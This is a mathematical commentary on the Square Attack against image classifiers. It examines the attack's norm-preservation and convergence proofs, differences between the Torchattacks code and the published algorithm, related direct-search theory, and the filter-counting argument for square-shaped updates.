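Andriushchenko and colleagues prove, as their Proposition 1, that every proposal has norm exactly $\epsilon$ before clipping. The proof is a piece of bookkeeping. Write $\nu$ for the old perturbation and $\nu'$ for the new one, $W$ for all the pixels in either window, and $\overline{W}$ for the rest of the image. The pixels in $\overline{W}$ don't change. Within $W$, everything outside $W_1$ is now zero, and $W_1$ has norm $\epsilon^i_{\text{avail}}$ in channel $i$. So

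$$
\begin{aligned}
\|\nu'\|_2^2 &= \|\nu_{\overline{W}}\|_2^2+\sum_{i=1}^{c}\left(\epsilon^i_{\text{avail}}\right)^2\\
&= \|\nu_{\overline{W}}\|_2^2+\sum_{i=1}^{c}\left(\|\nu_{W,i}\|_2^2+\frac{\epsilon_{\text{unused}}^2}{c}\right)\\
&= \|\nu_{\overline{W}}\|_2^2+\|\nu_W\|_2^2+\epsilon_{\text{unused}}^2\\
&= \|\nu\|_2^2+\left(\epsilon^2-\|\nu\|_2^2\right)=\epsilon^2.
\end{aligned}
$$

The printed version omits the label for the old perturbation in one line, which makes that step look circular, but the argument is sound.

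The proof does not require the windows to be separate, and early in a run they often overlap. The published starting value for untargeted L2 attacks on ImageNet is $p=0.1$, twice the L-infinity value, so the first windows in a 224-pixel image are 71 pixels wide and about half of all pairs overlap. By the end of a run of 10,000 queries, the windows are 4 pixels wide and only about one pair in a thousand overlaps.

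When the two windows overlap, step 5 counts the shared pixels once because it measures the norm over the union of the windows. Adding the windows' squared norms separately would count those pixels twice and exceed the budget. Step 6 sets $W_2$ to zero before it fills $W_1$, so the shared pixels end up with the new content. In the opposite order, the attack would erase part of the pattern it had just written. If the two windows coincide, $W_2$ supplies no additional budget, and the attack only mixes the new pattern into the existing perturbation.

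Clipping can still reduce the norm afterwards. If a pixel value is 0.95 in the original and the attack adds 0.29, clipping leaves a change of only 0.05, and the squared norm falls by about 0.08. Clipping never makes a change larger, because the original value is between 0 and 1. The perturbation therefore stays within the budget, and $\epsilon_{\text{unused}}^2$ is never negative. If the attack accepts the clipped image, its next proposal puts the missing amount into the new $W_1$. If that window is also very bright, clipping removes much of it again.

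The proof also assumes that the divisions in steps 4 and 6 are possible. The first fails if $W_1$ contains no perturbation in some channel. This is bound to happen in a long run, because a small window will eventually land inside a larger one that an earlier proposal emptied. The second fails if the new pattern exactly cancels the old content, which should be very rare.

### The starting grid and the code

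The L2 attack starts with a 5 by 5 grid of tiles instead of stripes. It puts a two-peaked pattern in each tile, scales the whole perturbation to norm $\epsilon$, and clips the result. In Torchattacks, each tile gets its own random orientation, and its own random sign in each channel. The tiles for a 224-pixel image are 44 pixels wide, which leaves a 2-pixel border with no perturbation at first. With a budget of 5, the 25 tiles and three channels share a squared norm of 25, so each tile has a norm of 0.577 per channel. Its two peaks then change their pixels by about 0.18, fourteen times what an even spread would allow. The search begins with this concentrated perturbation, already at full budget apart from clipping, and uses its queries to move it around. The choice of starting pattern mattered less here than in the L-infinity attack.

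The windows shrink at the same points as before, but never below a side of 3. Andriushchenko and colleagues don't explain this limit, but the reason may be that the pattern needs two halves of opposite sign. A single pixel can't hold both, and 3 is the smallest odd side that can. On ImageNet, the untargeted attack never reaches the limit. On MNIST, where images are only 28 pixels wide, the same starting value gives windows 9 pixels wide, which would shrink to a single pixel without the limit. With 10,000 queries, the windows reach the minimum size after iteration 1,000 and stay there for the last nine tenths of the run.

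Torchattacks adds three steps that Algorithm 3 leaves out. It raises even sides to the next odd number, presumably because an even side has no middle row and the formula then puts the peak off-centre. It scales each half of the pattern separately to the same norm. In the 5 by 5 pattern above, the wider half would otherwise have 54% of the squared norm. It also adds $10^{-12}$ to the norms it divides by, so an empty window receives the new pattern with nothing mixed in.

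Finally, Torchattacks rescales the entire perturbation to norm $\epsilon$ just before clipping. By Proposition 1 this should only correct rounding errors, but on colour images it also shrinks a perturbation that has become too large. This happens because, in step 5, Torchattacks measures the norm of the two windows over all the channels together and then gives that full amount to every channel. Suppose all three channels look like the one in the example, with a budget of 5. Algorithm 3 would give $W_1$ a total squared norm of 1.5. Torchattacks gives it 3.9, which brings the squared norm of the whole perturbation to 27.4 instead of 25. The final rescaling reduces $W_1$ to about 3.6 and the squared norm in the rest of the image by nearly 9%. Each proposal therefore moves more than twice as much perturbation into $W_1$ as the published algorithm would, and slightly weakens the perturbation at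 every other pixel. This changes the proposal distribution and means that proposals are no longer purely local, which could help or hurt the attack.

The published size schedule may not be the best one for the L2 attack. Yatsura and colleagues tested the attack on five CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist L2 perturbations, with limits of 500 to 5,000 queries. AutoAttack's schedule, which keeps the windows large for longer, beat the published one on every network at every limit. In their L-infinity tests with 5,000 queries, the published schedule usually did better. On one of the five networks, 78.7% of the test images survived 5,000 queries of the L2 attack under the published schedule and 77.6% under AutoAttack's. Using learned controllers for size and colour lowered this to 75.8%. Large windows apparently stay useful for longer under an L2 budget, perhaps because even a wide pattern puts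 much of its norm into a few pixels.

*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) adapts the two-window scheme to the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, by replacing every L2 norm in Algorithm 3 with an L1 norm. Plain clipping worked poorly with the L1 norm, so this version triples the perturbation and then moves to the nearest image that satisfies both the L1 budget and the range from 0 to 1.

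## The convergence proof and its limits

Proposition 1 concerns the size of the perturbation and doesn't show that the search makes progress. Andriushchenko and colleagues address progress in Proposition 2, which limits how steep the loss can remain after a given number of steps. The proposition covers a modified form of the L-infinity attack. They consider the L2 attack much harder to analyse and leave it out.

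### The assumptions

The proposition is about random search on a function $g$ of $d$ variables, where $x_t$ is the current point at step $t$ and $\delta_t$ the random update drawn there. The assumptions are:

- The function is L-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. (This $L$ is a number that measures curvature, not the margin loss.)
- There is no constraint, so the search may go anywhere.
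- The updates average to zero: $\mathbb{E}[\delta_t]=0$.
- Their average squared length has a limit: $\mathbb{E}\|\delta_t\|_2^2\le\gamma_t^2C$, where $\gamma_t$ is the step size and $C$ a constant.
- For every vector $v$, $\mathbb{E}|\langle\delta_t,v\rangle|\ge\tilde C\gamma_t\|v\|_2$, with a constant $\tilde C>0$.

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products. To a first approximation, an update changes the loss by its inner product with the gradient. The last assumption therefore requires a typical update to change the loss noticeably, whichever way the gradient points.

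If a run of $T$ steps uses the step size $\gamma_t=\gamma/\sqrt{T}$, then

$$\min_{t=0,\dots,T}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla g(x_t)\|_2\le\frac{2}{\gamma\tilde C\sqrt{T}}\left(g(x_0)-\mathbb{E}\,g(x_{T+1})+\frac{\gamma^2CL}{2}\right).$$

The right-hand side shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The step size stays constant during a run, but a longer run needs a smaller step size.

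### The proof

1. An L-smooth function can't rise above its tangent by more than a quadratic term:

$$g(x_t+\delta_t)-g(x_t)\le a+q,\qquad a=\langle\delta_t,\nabla g(x_t)\rangle,\quad q=\tfrac12L\,\|\delta_t\|_2^2.$$

Here $a$ is the first-order change in the function, and $q$ is the most that curvature can add to it.

2. The search keeps the update only if it helps, so $g(x_{t+1})\le g(x_t)+\min\{0,a+q\}$.

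3. For any number $b$, $\min\{0,b\}=\tfrac12b-\tfrac12|b|$. Applied to $b=a+q$, this gives

$$g(x_{t+1})\le g(x_t)+\tfrac12(a+q)-\tfrac12|a+q|.$$

4. By the triangle inequality, $|a+q|\ge|a|-q$. The bound becomes $g(x_t)+\tfrac12a-\tfrac12|a|+q$.

5. Take the expectation. The updates average to zero wherever the search is, so the term $\tfrac12a$ disappears. The last two assumptions take care of the other terms, which leaves a guaranteed average decrease:

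$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(x_t)-g(x_{t+1})\big]\ \ge\ \tfrac12\gamma_t\Big(\tilde C\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla g(x_t)\|_2-CL\gamma_t\Big).$$

6. Solve for the gradient and add up the inequalities for $t=0$ to $T$. Each intermediate loss appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and the last remain. The smallest gradient is no larger than the average one. With the same step size $s$ throughout,

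$$\min_t\mathbb{E}\|\nabla g(x_t)\|_2\le\frac{2}{\tilde Cs}\cdot\frac{g(x_0)-\mathbb{E}\,g(x_{T+1})}{T+1}+\frac{LCs}{\tilde C}.$$

7. Larger steps reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting $s=\gamma/\sqrt{T}$ makes both shrink like $1/\sqrt{T}$, which gives the proposition.

A small example shows where the factor of one half comes from. Suppose that $a$ is $0.4$ or $-0.4$ with equal probability and that $q$ is $0.1$. The uphill update may raise the loss by 0.5, in which case the search discards it. The downhill update lowers the loss by at least 0.3. The average decrease is at least 0.15, while step 4 guarantees only 0.10. For squares, where every update is as likely as its opposite, a sharper version of step 4 would halve the curvature term. The number of queries calculated below would also halve, but little else would change.

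### A small gradient and a positive margin

The proposition guarantees that some point in the run has a small expected gradient, but it doesn't identify which one. That point could be a local minimum, a saddle point or part of a plateau, and the classifier may still classify the image correctly there. Bergou, Gorbunov and Richtárik (2019), in *Stochastic Three Points Method for Unconstrained Smooth Minimization*, prove a very similar theorem and note that it covers the best point of the run, not the last. They add that the loss never rises, so the last point has a loss no higher than that point's.

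If a defence masks gradients by flattening the loss around the original image, the gradient there is close to zero before the first query, and the starting point already satisfies the proposition's conclusion. The proposition therefore doesn't explain why the attack works against classifiers with masked gradients.

### Squares with independent signs

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that the assumptions hold for a variant in which every pixel and channel of the square gets its own random sign, instead of one sign per channel. These updates average to zero by symmetry. A square of side $h$ in an image with $c$ channels changes $ch^2$ values by $2\epsilon$ each, so the squared length of the update is always $4c\epsilon^2h^2$.

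The inner product takes two standard inequalities. Khintchine's inequality concerns sums with random signs. If $\rho_1,\rho_2,\dots$ are independent and equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big|\sum_i\rho_ia_i\Big|\ge\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_ia_i^2}.$$

With two coefficients equal to 1, the sum is 0 half the time and $\pm2$ otherwise. Its average absolute value is therefore 1, which equals the lower bound in the inequality. By Jensen's inequality, the average length of a random vector is at least the length of its average.

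Now let $V$ be a copy of $v$ with everything outside the random square set to zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}|\langle\delta,v\rangle|\ \ge\ \sqrt2\,\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|V\|_2\ \ge\ \sqrt2\,\epsilon\,\|\mathbb{E}V\|_2\ =\ \frac{\sqrt2\,\epsilon h^2}{w^2}\|v\|_2.$$

The first step applies Khintchine's inequality to the signs, with the square's position fixed. The second applies Jensen's inequality to the position. The final equality holds because each pixel falls inside the square with probability $h^2/w^2$, so the average of $V$ over all positions is $(h^2/w^2)\,v$.

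That probability is the same for every pixel only because the variant lets squares wrap around, so that a square leaving the image on the right re-enters on the left. (The printed algorithm lists $w+1$ offsets in each direction instead of $w$, which counts one position twice.) The actual attack doesn't wrap, so its squares, when 50 pixels wide, cover a corner pixel about 1,500 times less often than they would with wrapping. If the gradient were concentrated in that corner, the guaranteed inner product would shrink by the same factor. Since the released code never reaches the last row or column, a gradient confined to those pixels would have an inner product of zero with every update.

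### Squares with constant signs

The inner product assumption fails for the published squares. When a channel has the same sign throughout the square, the inner product depends only on the sum of $v$ over the square in each channel. If those sums are zero at every position of the square, no update has a first-order effect in the direction $v$.

Andriushchenko and colleagues give a counterexample for squares of side 2, but it contains a mistake. They set the entry in row $k$ and column $l$ to $(-1)^{kl}$ and state that every 2 by 2 window sums to zero. The product $kl$ is odd only when both numbers are odd, which happens once in each window. Every window therefore has three plus signs and one minus, and sums to 2. A checkerboard, $(-1)^{k+l}$, does what they intended:

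```
(-1)^(kl)        (-1)^(k+l)

- + - +          + - + -
+ + + +          - + - +
- + - +          + - + -
+ + + +          - + - +
```

Their conclusion is correct, and it holds for any side $h$ of 2 or more, not just side 2. The checkerboard works for every even side. A pattern that works for every $h$ has rows of constant value that repeat every $h$ rows and sum to zero over one period. With side 3, for example, the row values could be 1, −1, 0, repeating. Any three neighbouring rows then sum to zero, and so does every 3 by 3 window.

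The larger these squares are, the more gradient patterns they miss. In a 224-pixel image, each channel of the gradient has 50,176 values, but squares of side 50 have only 30,625 possible positions, so their effect depends on only 30,625 different sums of those values. They therefore miss 19,551 independent patterns, or 39% of the total. Squares of side 3 miss 892, under 2%, and one-pixel squares miss none because the signs cannot differ within a single pixel. Squares of one size will often detect a pattern that squares of another size miss. For example, the three-row pattern above is missed at sides 3, 6, 9 and 18 but not at sides 4 or 13.

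The proof does give something weaker for constant signs. Its first four steps and the averaging to zero never use the inner product assumption, so one can sum the inequalities without it. This gives

$$\min_t\mathbb{E}|\langle\nabla g(x_t),\delta_t\rangle|\le\frac{2\,(g(x_0)-\mathbb{E}\,g(x_{T+1}))}{T+1}+L\,\mathbb{E}\|\delta\|_2^2$$

for squares of a fixed size. At some point, then, the gradient summed over a random square is small on average, apart from the curvature term. The gradient itself may still be large if it varies finely enough to cancel within each square. Neighbouring gradients tend to agree in practice, so this may be a smaller loss than it seems, and the published attack in fact needs fewer queries than the variant with the proof.

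### What the constants require

A bound of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ may need a hundred queries or a billion, depending on the constants. For independent-sign squares they follow from the inequalities above. Take the step size to be the length of an update, $s=2\epsilon h\sqrt c$. Then $C=1$, and dividing the guaranteed inner product by $s$ gives

$$\tilde C=\frac{\sqrt2\,\epsilon h^2/w^2}{2\epsilon h\sqrt c}=\frac{h}{\sqrt{2c}\,w^2}.$$

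For a colour image 224 pixels wide and squares of side 50, $\tilde C$ is about 0.0004.

Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the initial loss and the lowest value it can take, and let $G$ be the gradient norm that the search should reach. Suppose for now that the attacker can choose freely how far to move each value. The best choice of $\gamma$ makes the two terms of the bound equal, and the required number of steps is

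$$T=\frac{8CL\Delta}{\tilde C^2G^2}=\frac{16\,c\,w^4}{h^2}\cdot\frac{L\Delta}{G^2}\approx4.8\times10^7\cdot\frac{L\Delta}{G^2}.$$

The ratio $L\Delta/G^2$ depends on the network, but it can't be arbitrarily small. On an L-smooth function, the squared gradient norm at the start is at most $2L\Delta$, because otherwise one well-chosen gradient step would take the loss below its lowest value. So until $T$ exceeds about 24 million, the bound allows a gradient larger than any the function could have had at the start, and the attack is usually limited to 10,000 queries.

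The worst case behind this number is a gradient concentrated in one pixel, which a square of side 50 covers only 5% of the time. If the gradient instead has equal strength everywhere, every square contains the same share of it, $\|V\|_2=(h/w)\|v\|_2$, and the proof no longer needs Jensen's inequality. The constant improves to $\tilde C=1/\sqrt{2d}$, with $d=cw^2$, and the requirement falls by a factor of 20 to $2.4\times10^6\cdot L\Delta/G^2$. This better constant would apply if all the gradients encountered during the search were evenly spread, because the proof uses the inner product assumption only for those gradients, as Bergou and colleagues point out for their own version.

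In the actual attack, however, the attacker can't choose how far to move each value. It is always $2\epsilon$. With that step, the bound from the sixth step of the proof becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,w^2\Delta}{\epsilon h^2(T+1)}+2\sqrt2\,\epsilon dL.$$

The first term vanishes as $T$ grows, but the second remains, so the bound can't fall below it. The second term doesn't depend on $h$ because smaller squares make shorter updates but are less likely to hit the gradient, and these effects cancel exactly. Shrinking the squares therefore doesn't produce convergence under this proof. It only slows the first term's fall, by a factor of 278 when the side shrinks from 50 to 3.

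With a budget of 0.05 on a 224-pixel colour image, the floor is about $21{,}300L$. Opposite corners of the allowed box are 38.8 apart, so the gradient can't change by more than $38.8L$ between any two points in it. If the gradient is zero at some point in the box, it is far below the floor at every other point, and the bound can't be used to tell good points from bad ones. For an evenly spread gradient, the floor shrinks with the squares to $2\sqrt2\,\epsilon chwL$, which is about $4{,}750L$ at side 50 and $95L$ at side 1. Even $95L$ is above the $38.8L$ limit, so the bound is still uninformative for such a box.

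### Clipping, kinks and steps

Clipping is the most serious of the remaining differences between the proposition and the attack, because clipped updates no longer average to zero. A value at the upper end of its range either stays put or drops by $2\epsilon$, so on average it drops by $\epsilon$. If the loss rises with this value, the lower end is the right one. From the upper end, the terms $\tfrac12a-\tfrac12|a|$ in the proof still give the full guaranteed decrease. From the lower end, the only possible change raises the loss, so $a$ is never negative and the two terms cancel.

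That cancellation is correct, because a value already at the best end of its range can't be improved. But the gradient can still be nonzero there. If the loss has the same nonzero gradient throughout the box, for example, its minimum is at a corner, where the gradient is as large as anywhere else. A theorem that the gradient converges to zero would therefore be false for the attack with its budget, however the squares were chosen.

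Smoothness fails too. Andriushchenko and colleagues mention networks with softplus, swish or ELU units as examples that satisfy it. The ImageNet networks on which they test the attack use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, and so have a kink at zero. A kink can stop a search whose updates come from a limited list. Take

$$g(x,y)=|x-y|-0.1\,(x+y)$$

and start at $(0,0)$. Changing only $x$ or only $y$ raises the function in either direction, whatever the step size, although raising both together lowers it. An absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, so a small network can compute this function exactly.

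The margin loss adds another kink wherever the highest-scoring wrong class changes, because it contains a maximum, but this kink doesn't invalidate the proof. The maximum is subtracted, so the margin loss is the smallest of the differences $f_y-f_k$ over the wrong classes $k$. If each difference is smooth, the inequality in the first step of the proof holds for the class $k$ that scores highest before the update. If another wrong class scores highest afterward, the margin loss is even lower than the difference for $k$. The rest of the proof then works with the gradient of that difference.

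The step sizes don't match the proposition either, which requires steps that get smaller as the query limit grows. With a budget of 0.05 on ImageNet, the attack's updates before clipping start at a length of 8.7 and end at 0.52, whatever the limit. A higher limit only adds queries at each size. Since a square can't be smaller than one pixel, no schedule could bring the length below 0.17.

### Guarantees for other random searches

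The rate is ordinary for methods of this kind. The stochastic three points method of Bergou and colleagues draws a random direction, tests a step forwards and a step backwards, and keeps the best of the two new points and the old one. Their assumption about the directions is nearly the same as Proposition 2's. Testing both signs removes the factor of one half from the guaranteed progress but takes a second query. For normally distributed directions that cover the whole image, their fixed-step theorem gives about $9.5\times10^5\cdot L\Delta/G^2$ queries when $d$ is 150,528, which is a fiftieth of the figure for squares of side 50.

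Their version also allows the norm of the gradient to depend on the directions. For example, if a method changes one coordinate at a time, the natural norm is the sum of the absolute slopes. Choosing the norm this way can improve the worst case somewhat for independent-sign squares, but it can't make the proof apply to constant signs, because every norm is positive for a nonzero pattern.

Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, showed that methods with normally distributed random directions usually need at most $d$ times as many iterations as gradient methods. Those methods use the size of the change in the function to set the length of each move. The Square Attack ignores that size and only keeps or discards each step. This doesn't seem to slow the search much in theory, since the dependence on $d$ is linear in both cases.

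Most modern theory of search without gradients covers algorithms that adjust the step size to the results. In direct search, the algorithm tries some directions, usually enlarges the step after a success and shrinks it after a failure. *Revisiting Theoretical Guarantees of Direct-Search Methods* (Dzahini, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2024) classifies these algorithms by what counts as a success. Under simple decrease, any improvement counts, as in the Square Attack. Under sufficient decrease, the loss must fall by a minimum amount that depends on the step size. A loss with a lower limit can't fall by such an amount forever, so the steps must eventually shrink to zero, and the proofs rely on this. If the algorithm tries a fixed set of directions, the number of queries grows with $d^2$ in the worst case. Trying a random direction and its opposite instead reduces this to $d$. *Direct search based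 on probabilistic descent* (Gratton, Royer and colleagues, 2014) proves the $1/\sqrt{k}$ rate after $k$ iterations with overwhelming probability, whereas Proposition 2 gives it only for an average over runs.

Much stronger results exist for the (1+1) evolution strategy, which has the same keep-or-discard rule. Auger and Hansen proved linear convergence on functions that keep their shape when one zooms in on the optimum. Linear convergence is fast despite its name, because the distance to the optimum shrinks by a constant factor per step. *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-Evolution Strategy with Success-Based Step-Size Adaptation* (2021) covers convex quadratic functions, and *Convergence rate of the (1+1)-evolution strategy on locally strongly convex functions* (2022) covers a broader class. These functions are bowl-shaped near the optimum, which is a strong assumption to make about a network's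 loss. *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (Glasmachers, 2017) uses much weaker assumptions that allow discontinuous and very rugged functions. It establishes a limit point that is critical in a generalised sense and describes when the strategy can instead get stuck too early.

None of this transfers directly to the Square Attack, because the strategy adapts its step size and draws from a normal distribution, but one idea carries over. The 2022 paper uses the fact that the strategy only compares function values, so any increasing transformation of the function leaves its path unchanged. The same is true of the Square Attack with a fixed schedule, so the smoothness assumption in Proposition 2 only needs to hold for some increasing transformation of the loss.

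A separate theory covers functions with kinks. Dzahini and colleagues give a convergence theorem for direct search on functions that are only Lipschitz, meaning that their slope is bounded. The theorem requires the search directions to fill the whole sphere densely in the long run, which an attack with a few sizes and signs can't do because its list of directions is finite. Dzahini and colleagues also describe the number of queries needed on such functions as largely unexplored. More is known about methods that estimate the gradient of a slightly blurred function. Xia, Lin and Deng (2025), in *Revisiting Randomized Smoothing*, prove bounds on the number of queries these methods need, without assuming a global limit on the slope. The bounds are for reaching a point where some average of the gradients within a small radius is close to zero, since finding a point that is nearly stationary in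 the stricter sense is intractable in general.

### Proofs that include the budget

Andriushchenko and colleagues leave out the constraint, remarking that constrained nonconvex problems are notoriously harder when the function values are noisy. But an ordinary classifier's scores aren't noisy, and an earlier score-based attack had a convergence proof that included the budget. In *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018) estimate the gradient from pairs of queries along random directions. They use the estimate to choose the best corner of the L-infinity box and move the image part of the way towards it, so the image never leaves the box.

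In place of the gradient norm, they use the Frank-Wolfe gap,

$$\max_{x'\in\mathcal X}\ \langle x'-x,\,-\nabla g(x)\rangle,$$

where $\mathcal X$ is the set of images within the budget. This is the largest improvement available inside the box if the loss were linear. It is zero exactly when no permitted move helps to first order, even if the gradient is large. Their theorem makes the smallest gap along the way shrink like $1/\sqrt{T}$, but it asks for $Td$ random directions at each of $T$ iterations. A hundred iterations on a 224-pixel colour image would take 1.5 billion of them. In their experiments, 25 per iteration could be enough. Chen, Zhou and colleagues also assume smoothness. They concede that it fails for networks in general and appeal to evidence that batch normalisation, a common rescaling step inside networks, makes the loss smoother.

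The same gap gives a guarantee for the simplest form of the Square Attack, with one-pixel squares on a one-channel image. Every value is at one end of its range. At such a corner, the gap is the sum of the absolute slopes of the values at the wrong end, each multiplied by the width of its range, which is at most $2\epsilon$. A query moves any particular value to its other end with probability $1/(2d)$, and curvature can spoil the gain from one such move by at most $2L\epsilon^2$. Adding up the expected decreases as before gives

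$$\min_t\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]\le\frac{2d\Delta}{T+1}+2L\epsilon^2d.$$

The second term is again a floor, but a sensible one, since it is the most that curvature could change the loss between opposite corners of the box. If the loss is nearly linear within the budget, the search gets close to the best corner. On MNIST, where $d$ is 784, the first term falls to $\Delta$ after about 1,600 queries. The argument fails for larger squares because one square can cover some values at the right end and others at the wrong end. The search may then reject every available square while many single pixels are still wrong.

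General theory also covers this kind of constraint, since the budget and the pixel range together only give each value a lower and an upper limit. In *Direct search based on probabilistic feasible descent*, Gratton, Royer and colleagues (2019) draw random directions that approximately respect such limits, and they prove convergence with bounds on the number of evaluations. *Stochastic Direct Search Method for Blind Resource Allocation* (2022) describes the measure they use, the steepest first-order decrease available from a permitted move of length at most 1. The Square Attack's clipped squares point into the box formed by these limits, as the theory requires. However, its step size cannot go to zero, and with constant signs it also lacks a descent direction for some gradients.

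### Squares and scattered pixels

The calculation for independent signs hardly uses the shape of the square. It uses the number of pixels that an update changes and the probability that each pixel is changed. Both would be the same for an update that changed $h^2$ pixels scattered at random over the image, so the constants would be the same too. In experiments, however, squares need far fewer queries than scattered pixels.

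The bound also implies the wrong square size. The required number of steps is proportional to $1/h^2$, so it is smallest when the square covers the whole image, which amounts to random noise in every pixel. This is because the assumptions allow any gradient direction, including one that is nonzero only at a single pixel, which a small square will usually miss. A reason to prefer compact squares has to come from how image classifiers respond to neighbouring pixels, which Proposition 2 does not account for because it treats the classifier as an arbitrary smooth function.

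## The argument from convolution for square updates

Roith and colleagues say the attack rests on the observation that convolutional networks are vulnerable to square-shaped changes. Andriushchenko and colleagues also offer reasons for this vulnerability. They try to justify the square shape by counting filter positions in the network's first layer, and they try to justify giving each colour channel a single sign throughout the square by making a comparison with the gradient.

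### Counting filter positions

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The first-layer filters are 3 pixels wide in VGG-16 and 7 pixels wide in ResNet-50, two standard ImageNet networks. Because the operation is linear, the change in the output depends only on the change in the image.

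Take a single channel and a filter of $s$ by $s$ weights $w_{i,j}$. If the attacker changes the pixels in a region $S$ by at most $\epsilon$ each, the output $z$ at any position changes by at most

$$|\Delta z|\le\epsilon\sum_{(i,j)\,\text{over}\,S}|w_{i,j}|,$$

where the sum runs over the weights that lie on top of changed pixels. (The attack's updates can change a value by $2\epsilon$, which doubles the bound for every shape.) The bound is largest when all $s^2$ pixels under the filter belong to $S$. We can call such a position complete. An isolated pixel affects $s^2$ different outputs, but it reaches each of them through one weight only.

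Proposition 3 gives the largest number of complete positions that a region of $k$ pixels can contain, provided that $k\ge s^2$:

$$N^*=(a-s+1)(b-s+1)+(r-s+1)^+,$$

with $a=\lfloor\sqrt k\rfloor$, $b=\lfloor k/a\rfloor$ and $r=k-ab$. The plus sign at the end means that a negative number counts as zero. The best region is a rectangle of $a$ by $b$ pixels, as close to a square as $k$ allows, with any leftover pixels in a row along one side. If $k=h^2$, it is the square of side $h$.

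For 36 pixels and a filter 3 pixels wide, the counts are:

| Region | Complete positions | Partly covered positions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 16 | 48 |
| 4 by 9 | 14 | 52 |
| 3 by 12 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 by 18 | 0 | 80 |
| 36 pixels far apart | 0 | 324 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove the proposition by growing the region one pixel at a time. With $s=3$, the smallest region that contains a complete position is a 3 by 3 square. Adding three pixels along one side makes it 3 by 4 and adds a second position. Lengthening the rectangle further takes three pixels per position, so it would reach four positions at 18 pixels. Building on the longer side takes fewer pixels. The first three add one position and the fourth adds another, which makes a 4 by 4 square with four positions at 16 pixels. In general, the first $s$ pixels of a new row add one position, and every later pixel in that row adds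 one more. Longer rows therefore need fewer pixels per position, and always building on the longer side keeps the region nearly square.

Strictly speaking, this shows only that each pixel is well placed given the earlier ones. A region that lagged behind at first might overtake the greedy one later. When $k$ is a perfect square, the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a classical lower bound on the area of combined shapes, rules this out. A region with $N$ complete positions contains $N$ overlapping $s$ by $s$ squares, and the inequality gives

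$$\sqrt k\ \ge\ \sqrt N+s-1.$$

So $N$ is at most $(\sqrt k-s+1)^2$, which is exactly what the square achieves.

### From the count to the network

The proposition is correct, but it falls well short of showing that squares make the attack more effective. The derivation starts from the largest change at any single output, and one complete position is enough to maximise the bound on that change. By this measure, the 3 by 12 rectangle is as good as the 6 by 6 square.

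Adding the bounds over all outputs doesn't favour the square either. Away from the image's edge, every changed pixel passes under each of the filter's weights once, so it contributes $\epsilon\sum|w_{i,j}|$ to the total wherever it is. The total is therefore the same for the square as for 36 scattered pixels, but the square concentrates it on 64 outputs instead of 324. This could well matter, since a ReLU unit's output stays at zero unless its input rises above zero, and a few large changes may achieve this where many small ones don't. But that is a hypothesis about the network that isn't part of the proposition.

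The bound is also hard to reach. An output changes by the full amount only if the sign of each pixel's change matches the sign of the weight above it (or is opposite to it everywhere). Here are two simple filters with nine weights, at a complete position where every pixel changes by $\epsilon$:

| Filter | Upper bound | One sign throughout | Independent signs, typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights equal to 1 | $9\epsilon$ | $9\epsilon$ | $3\epsilon$ |
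| Columns of −1, 0 and 1 | $6\epsilon$ | $0$ | $2.4\epsilon$ |

The second filter detects vertical edges. Its weights sum to zero, so it doesn't respond inside a square of constant colour. Independent signs affect it more, and one-pixel vertical stripes of random sign affect it more still, because they change its output by the maximum, $6\epsilon$, at about half of all positions.

Filters like this are common. According to *Convergent Learning* (2015), the first layer of a network trained on natural images tends to learn oriented edge filters and blobs of colour. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured how strongly whole sets of first-layer filters respond to patterns of different frequencies. In VGG and ResNet models and in networks trained on ImageNet, the response was strongest at intermediate frequencies and weak at very low and very high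 ones. A large constant square consists mostly of low frequencies, so its interior is close to the patterns these layers suppress.

Colour filters partly restore the argument, because they have a separate grid of weights for each channel. If a filter has positive weights for red and negative ones for green and blue, a square that raises red and lowers the other two reaches the full bound everywhere in its interior. A square that raises all three channels may produce no change. The attack chooses from only eight colours, so it will regularly pick the right one.

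For edge filters, however, the ranking of shapes reverses. They can respond only where a square partly covers the filter, and a rectangle of $a$ by $b$ pixels has

$$2(s-1)(a+b)$$

such positions, as long as both sides are at least $s-1$. This number is proportional to the perimeter, which is smallest for a square. A filter 7 pixels wide has 1,200 partly covered positions around a 50 by 50 square and 1,500 around a 25 by 100 rectangle.

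The starting stripes complicate the argument further because each new square replaces whatever was there before. Inside the square, an edge filter whose weights sum to zero in each channel returns to its output for the original photograph, except where values are clipped at 0 or 1. The square therefore removes the stripes' effect on that filter. The resulting change in output may help the attack, but this mechanism has little to do with fitting as many filters as possible into the square.

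Chowers and Weiss also found that networks classify about as well when their first layer keeps its random initial weights throughout training. These random filters respond about equally to all frequencies. Attacking both such a network and an ordinary one would test fairly directly how much the first layer matters.

### Small squares and mild rectangles

The condition $k\ge s^2$ excludes squares narrower than the filter, which contain no complete positions. On ImageNet, the untargeted attack's squares shrink to 6 pixels after 4,000 iterations, so for ResNet-50's 7-pixel filters the proposition doesn't apply to the last 6,000 of 10,000 queries. For filters 3 pixels wide, it applies until the end, when each square contains exactly one complete position. Attacks that succeed quickly never reach these small sizes.

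For small squares, a similar count can replace the proposition. One can count the filter positions that contain the whole region instead of those inside it. A 7-pixel filter has 16 positions that contain a 4 by 4 square, but none that contain a 2 by 8 rectangle. The square is again the best rectangle for a given area, though here the change reaches each output through only a small part of the filter's weights.

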